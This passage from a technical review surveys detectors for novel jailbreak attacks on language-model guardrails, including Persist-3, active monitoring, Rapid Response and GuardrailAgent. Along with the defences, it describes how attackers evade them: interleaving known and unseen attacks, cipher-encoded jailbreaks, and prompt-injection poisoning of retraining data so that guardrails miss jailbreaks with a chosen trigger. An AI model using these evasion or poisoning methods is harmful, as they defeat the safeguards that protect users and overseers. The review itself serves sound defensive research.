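The correlation is this high partly because Persist-3 raises its alarm on nearly the same quantity. It still shows that one close match among the known sources is enough to hide a new source, however much the new source differs from the rest. Qian and colleagues also prove that if an unseen source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell them apart.

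Their guarantee for detection is weak with a window of only ten prompts. If *K* is the number of known sources, *Δ* the nearest-source separation and *b* the largest possible evidence, the chance of an alarm once the old source has left the window is at least

1 − 3*K* × exp(−20*Δ*² / *b*²)

With ten known sources and 99 calibration prompts for each, *b* is 4.61. If every prompt had the lowest possible p-value for every source, Persist-3 would be certain to raise an alarm, but the formula guarantees only a 71% chance of one. Below a separation of about 1.9, the formula gives no guarantee. It shows that detection improves with longer windows and greater separation, but it is less useful for predicting a detection rate.

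Failing to flag a new source may do little harm if it is close to a known one, since a detector trained on the known source may also recognize the new one. But two sources can be close in the 32 numbers used to compare them and still differ in ways that affect another detector.

An attacker can also try to confuse Persist-3 by mixing known and unseen attacks. When Qian and colleagues alternated blocks of the two, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the unseen blocks if each block had 12 prompts, but in only 8% if each had three. Even with three-prompt blocks, it raised an alarm during at least one unseen block in 61% of the series.

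### Adding the test to existing guardrails

Qian and colleagues then combined each detector with one of two guardrails, MTK and PromptGuard 2. The guardrail checks every prompt as usual. After Persist-3 or SR-DKW raises an alarm, every later prompt in the series goes to a stricter review, which the researchers assume stops any attack. They replayed recorded prompts against Llama-2 in 50 configurations and counted how many of the originally successful jailbreaks each combination blocked:

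| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points came from sending another 8% to 16% of prompts to review. Extra alarms can never reduce the number of blocked attacks, so a gain doesn't by itself show that the detectors flagged the right prompts. They blocked between five and eight successful attacks for every 100 extra prompts reviewed. About six in every 100 prompts in the replay were successful attacks, so choosing prompts at random might have worked about as well.

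Qian and colleagues also tried averaging the guardrail's own risk score over ten prompts, again raising an alarm after three threshold crossings. This blocked no additional attacks, but its threshold allowed fewer false alarms on switches between known sources than Persist-3's. They acknowledge that only a comparison at equal false alarm rates could show whether testing for new sources is better than other ways of deciding when to escalate.

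### Benign input also fits no attack class

Persist-3 would probably raise false alarms on ordinary chatbot traffic. A request for a recipe does not resemble any known jailbreak source, so a series of such requests would look like a new attack. Qian and colleagues did not test Persist-3 on benign prompts, and the false alarms they report are all on series of known attacks.

One solution is to include benign input among the known classes, as CLOSR does and as Fan and colleagues did in their second experiment. An input then counts as new only if it fits neither the known attacks nor benign input. RTV similarly compares a prompt with both harmless and openly harmful requests. But this approach requires a model of benign input, so unfamiliar legitimate input would again cause false alarms.

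Alternatively, an operator could start with a series of prompts already known to be attacks, perhaps by monitoring accounts that a guardrail has repeatedly flagged. But a series of only the flagged prompts would leave out the attacks that the guardrail misses. In the replay, Persist-3 and SR-DKW received every prompt, including those the guardrail had let through. An operator could copy this by including everything a flagged account sends, but some of those prompts would be harmless. An account that switched from jailbreaks to homework questions could then set off the same alarm as one that had found a new attack.

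## Layered systems and adding a class after its first appearance

Defenders usually combine designs, because each one lacks something they need. *A Data Mining Approach for Building Cost-Sensitive and Light Intrusion Detection Models* (Lee, Stolfo and Chan, 2004) recommends using misuse and anomaly detection together, partly because an anomaly detector that finds a new attack often can't determine what kind it is.

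A layered system might work like this:

1. A broad detector, such as a pooled classifier, checks every input and passes on the suspicious ones.
2. Specialists examine these and name any attack they recognize.
3. A novelty alarm, such as a normality model or an open-set test, checks the suspicious inputs that no specialist recognized.
4. An analyst reviews the alarms.
5. If some of the alarms come from a new kind of attack, the analyst gives it a label, and the defender trains a detector on the examples.

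### How errors pass between stages

Suppose the chatbot operator receives a million prompts, including 80 attacks from known classes and 20 from an unseen one. The percentages in this invented example refer to the prompts that reach each stage:

| Stage | Known attacks | Unseen attacks | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 80 | 20 | 999,900 |
| Broad detector flags | 76 (95%) | 10 (50%) | about 20,000 (2%) |
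| Specialists name | 57 (75%) | 0 | about 100 (0.5%) |
| Novelty alarm flags | 2 (10%) | 6 (60%) | about 200 (1%) |

The analyst gets about 365 alarms, 65 of them genuine, instead of the 20,000 that the broad detector would raise alone. But only 6 of the 20 unseen attacks reach the analyst. The broad detector misses 10 of the 20, and no later stage can recover those.

If the novelty alarm checked every prompt, it would catch 12 of the unseen attacks but raise about 10,000 false alarms. Qian and colleagues chose this arrangement when they added Persist-3 to existing guardrails.

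The false alarm figures in the example are probably too low. The broad detector has already flagged the benign prompts that reach the later stages, so a novelty alarm that flags 1% of ordinary prompts may flag a much larger share of these.

### What each stage costs

Running detectors on a network takes time and computing power. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues reduced this load by first using features that needed little computation. They scored features by how demanding they were to compute, giving 1 or 5 points to information from the first packet of a connection and 100 to statistics about many recent connections. Their system used more demanding features only when the rules based on less demanding ones could not classify a connection precisely enough.

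On the 1998 DARPA data, this reduced the average computation per connection from 223 points to 47 with one way of ordering the rules, and from 129 to 42 with another. Error rates stayed below 0.2%. The researchers trained and tested on different parts of the same data, so the test provides little evidence about unseen attacks. Most of the reduction came from recognizing normal connections early. If an unseen attack looked normal at first, the system would never compute the features that might reveal it.

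Misclassifying an attack can cost more than missing it. In the researchers' cost model, an intruder who gains administrator access to a machine of the lowest importance does 100 points of damage, and the correct response costs 40. If the system mistakes the attack for a flood of traffic, the wrong response costs 15 points and the damage still occurs, for a total of 115. This assumes that the wrong response does nothing to stop the attack, which the researchers call pessimistic.

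Human review is also expensive, and the number of alarms affects its quality. Lee and colleagues warn that an overloaded response team may raise its thresholds and ignore real attacks. An attacker can also overload the detector with traffic and then intrude unnoticed. For the 2004 report, Lee and colleagues modified Snort and Bro (now Zeek) to run the most valuable set of detection tasks the available computing power allowed.

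### Attaching a classifier for a new attack

The last stage of the layered system turns an unseen class into a known one. *Real Time Data Mining-based Intrusion Detection* (Lee, Stolfo and colleagues) describes an early system that automated much of this stage. When a detector found an anomaly, the system compared the data with past normal traffic, looked for patterns unique to the attack, trained a new model and sent it to all the detectors.

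Retraining on all the available data could take weeks or months at the time. Fan and Stolfo (2002), in *Ensemble-based Adaptive Intrusion Detection*, therefore proposed leaving the existing model unchanged and attaching a small classifier for the new attack. Lee and colleagues describe one version, in which the small classifier trains only on normal records and examples of the new attack. Simple rules combine the two:

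- If the old model recognizes a known attack, the system keeps that label.
- If the old model answers "normal" or "anomaly", the new classifier also checks the record.
- If the new classifier recognizes the new attack, the system reports it. Otherwise, it keeps the old model's answer.

Fan and Stolfo found that this was about as accurate as retraining a single model on everything, and 150 times faster. They intended the small classifier as a quick defense that a better single model could replace later.

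The rules protect the old model's ability to recognize known attacks, but they also preserve its mistakes. If the old model mislabels the new attack as a known one, the new classifier never receives the record. The new classifier can also raise false alarms on records that the old model correctly called normal. The defender could avoid these false alarms by sending the new classifier only the records that the old model flagged as anomalies, but it would then miss any attack that the old model called normal.

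### Updating the three designs

Adding a specialist leaves the others unchanged, but the new one needs a share of the permitted false alarms. In the earlier example with ten specialists and a total false positive rate of 1%, adding an eleventh would reduce detection of each known attack from 46% to 45%. This is a small loss for one new class, but it accumulates as more classes are added.

A pooled classifier has to be retrained to recognize a new attack. If the defender uses only examples of that attack, training may change weights the classifier needs for older attacks, and the classifier may stop recognizing them. Including the old examples reduces this risk but makes each round of training longer as the data accumulate. The defender must also retest the whole classifier, since any of its detection rates may have changed.

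A normality model needs no label for the new attack, and often no update, but it must be retrained as legitimate use changes. Each retraining risks including undetected attacks in the training data. Lee and colleagues point out this problem with Emerald, an earlier system that built its model of normal activity from historical records.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Labeling new data by hand is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tested whether a pooled classifier could label its own training data. They used prompts from February to December 2023 and first trained a three-billion-parameter language model on human-labeled prompts from the first month. Each week, the latest version of the model labeled the new prompts, and the researchers added these to the training data and retrained the model.

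They compared this continuous detector with the same model without retraining (the baseline), with Meta's PromptGuard, and with active monitoring, a separate method for finding unseen attacks:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Continuous detector | 0.2% |
| Baseline | 2.0% |
| Active monitoring | 4.1% |
| PromptGuard | 13.1% |

The figure for active monitoring includes only jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all attempts.

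The continuous detector did as well as one the researchers retrained every week with human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each version could still label most of the next week's prompts correctly.

The way the researchers built the dataset probably helped. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. The researchers drew ten a day, favoring templates that were popular or gaining votes, and combined them with different harmful requests, so the same templates appeared many times. The dates come from a simulation of how people chose jailbreaks.

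Self-labeling worked less well with less initial data. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the continuous detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98.0% without retraining and 99.8% when retrained with human labels. The detector's own labeling errors had apparently made it slightly worse.

Retraining on only part of the data also lowered the detection rate. With a full month of initial labels, the detector caught 97.8% when each update used only the half of the data it was least certain about, and 99.8% when each update used all the data.

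The detector also can't learn to recognize an attack that it labels benign, which is a more basic limitation. Retraining may even make it more confident in the mistake. A defender who expects unseen attacks therefore needs some other way to find them.

### Testing what a suspected jailbreak does

Active monitoring looks for the effect of a jailbreak and ignores its wording. It assumes that a general-purpose jailbreak will make a language model answer many different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues implemented it in three steps:

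1. Check whether the language model's answer is harmful, and ignore the prompt if it isn't.
2. Use another language model to separate the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. Replace the request with ten others, each about a different kind of harm, and flag the prompt if the answers contain at least five kinds.

The last step helps distinguish a jailbreak from a harmful request that the model happened to answer. Without a jailbreak, the model should refuse most of the new requests. If it keeps answering the original request instead, all the answers will contain the same kind of harm.

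The researchers also tried active monitoring on the two unseen automated attacks that the continuous detector had mostly missed. These are the shares detected among prompts that drew a harmful answer:

| Attack | Continuous detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

Active monitoring was much better at finding these unseen attacks. Most of its misses occurred because the second step could not separate the request from the rest of the prompt when part of the text was nonsense. Active monitoring also tends to miss jailbreaks written for a single request, because they stop working when the request changes.

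The method can act only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so the operator must either withhold each answer until the check finishes or accept some harm. It also uses extra computing power, although the first step removes most benign prompts before the ten additional tests.

The two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Active monitoring could catch about 43% of the jailbreaks that the continuous detector missed. Using both raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, so the improvement is hard to judge. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who could then add confirmed examples to the training data.

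### From one example to its variants

Once defenders have found a new jailbreak, they need to block its variants before attackers use them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they could do this from a single example. It used six jailbreak strategies, including Crescendo, which spreads a request over a conversation.

For each strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks that asked for different harmful content, a step the researchers call proliferation. They used these jailbreaks to update a guardrail in five ways, then tested it on new attacks of the same form and on variants it had not seen. For example, a guardrail trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code was also tested on requests in Morse code.

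The best method was to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, which screened the prompts. With one example of each strategy, this reduced the success rate of attacks of the same form by 99.6% and of the variants by 93.6%. Regular expressions, which match specified patterns in text, also worked well on attacks of the same form but much less well on the variants.

Proliferation was important to this result. With the fine-tuned guardrail, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded when the researchers used the full number of generated jailbreaks, compared with 12% when they repeated the original examples instead. These figures combine the familiar forms and the variants.

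The researchers set the threshold to keep refusals of ordinary prompts close to their original level, so the improvement did not come merely from blocking more prompts. However, they measured refusals on prompts from the same collection they used for training, and they acknowledge that this may have made the refusal rate lower than it would be on other traffic.

This is strong evidence that a classifier can generalize from one example to close variants, but not that it can detect an unseen class. The guardrail had an example of every strategy in the test. Examples of one strategy may also have helped it detect variants of another. For instance, one variant of Crescendo used encoded text, and the training data included the cipher attacks.

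Rapid response also depends on noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender could identify harmful answers after sending them to users. They note that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm. It is more suitable when an attacker needs many answers, since the defender then has time to respond.

### What followed Rapid Response

Production systems have since adopted the method, including Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections for its more capable models, according to *Rapid Poison* (2026). The paper also shows that attackers can use prompt injection to insert misleading examples into the retraining data. When these examples made up 1% of the data, they could make a classifier block nearly all harmless prompts of certain kinds or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks containing a chosen trigger. A defender who retrains automatically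 therefore needs to protect the source of the new examples and test each update before using it.

Later systems are also designed to find the new examples automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags a prompt as novel when its Mahalanobis distance from familiar input is large enough, then updates its guardrail, so the guardrail does not learn from attacks that go unflagged.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) criticizes this approach because harmful prompts that look like ordinary traffic may never trigger an update. It also argues that a second classifier used to find the guardrail's mistakes won't catch attacks that both miss. The paper proposes a system that looks for failures in production traffic and needs people to confirm only a few of them. This reduces the need for human labels, but any such system still has to find a failure before it can learn from it.

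### Combining detectors that use different signals

The layers of a system can also use different kinds of evidence instead of covering different attack classes. If one detector reads the prompt and another reads the answer, the second may still detect an attack that the first misses. Deciding how much weight to give each signal is difficult when the attack is new.

*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) is an early test from image recognition, where attackers make small changes to a picture so that a neural network mislabels it. It introduced ENAD, which combines three detectors based on the network's activations. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, one uses a one-class support vector machine (OCSVM) to draw a boundary around normal data, and one uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how the distances to nearby examples grow. A logistic regression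 combines their scores with learned weights.

The researchers tested two neural networks on three image collections. They first tuned the detectors on each attack separately, then on a single attack called FGSM. This gives 18 comparisons on the three other attacks:

| Detector with the highest AUROC | Tuned on the tested attack | Tuned only on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ENAD | 18 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| OCSVM alone | 0 | 9 of 18 |
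| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0 | 2 of 18 |
| LID alone | 0 | 0 |

Combining the detectors always helped when the researchers had examples of the attack, but often made detection worse when they did not. In the most extreme case, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.98 and OCSVM 0.96, but the combined detector, ENAD, scored only 0.60. LID scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing, and ENAD had probably learned to give LID too much weight because LID worked well on FGSM. Craighero and colleagues say that the best weights depend on the attack and suggest that averaging or voting might generalize better.

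*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) combines different signals to detect jailbreaks. The system first compares a prompt with about 2,400 stored prompts, then with summaries of 30 papers about jailbreak techniques. If it finds no match, the protected language model answers, and the system compares the answer with about 900 stored answers to jailbreaks.

With the language model ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. But it flagged 1.6% of benign prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The researchers did not compare the two at the same false positive rate. Checking a prompt with GuardrailAgent took 6.8 seconds and cost about $0.006. Checking the answer as well took another 3.6 seconds and brought the total cost to $0.009.

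The system already had information about most of the attacks in this test. Its stored prompts included examples of GCG and PAIR, and its paper summaries covered AutoDAN and TAP. The result therefore mainly measures how well the system recognizes known techniques.

In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues removed the outside material. Whenever the check on the answer caught a jailbreak that the check on the prompt had missed, the system stored the prompt to improve later detection. Detection from the prompt alone rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks.

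Much of this fast learning came from attacks that use a fixed template. Once the system had stored a few examples, it could recognize others with nearly the same wording. It did much worse on TAP and PAIR, which rewrite the prompt repeatedly and produce more varied text. The later prompts also used the same attack methods as the earlier ones, so the 80% is not a detection rate for unseen classes.

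The check on the answer limits how much the system can learn. In a test of the full system on jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the checks on the prompt missed 13.7%, and the check on the answer caught only 15.9% of those. The feedback process would therefore have stored only about one in six of the attacks that the prompt checks missed.

Errors in the stored examples can also cause false alarms. GuardrailAgent had collected a harmless request for a travel itinerary from a public set of jailbreaks, and later flagged a prompt asking for a one-day tour of Rome because it resembled that request. The collection process runs without human review by design, so nobody had checked the label.
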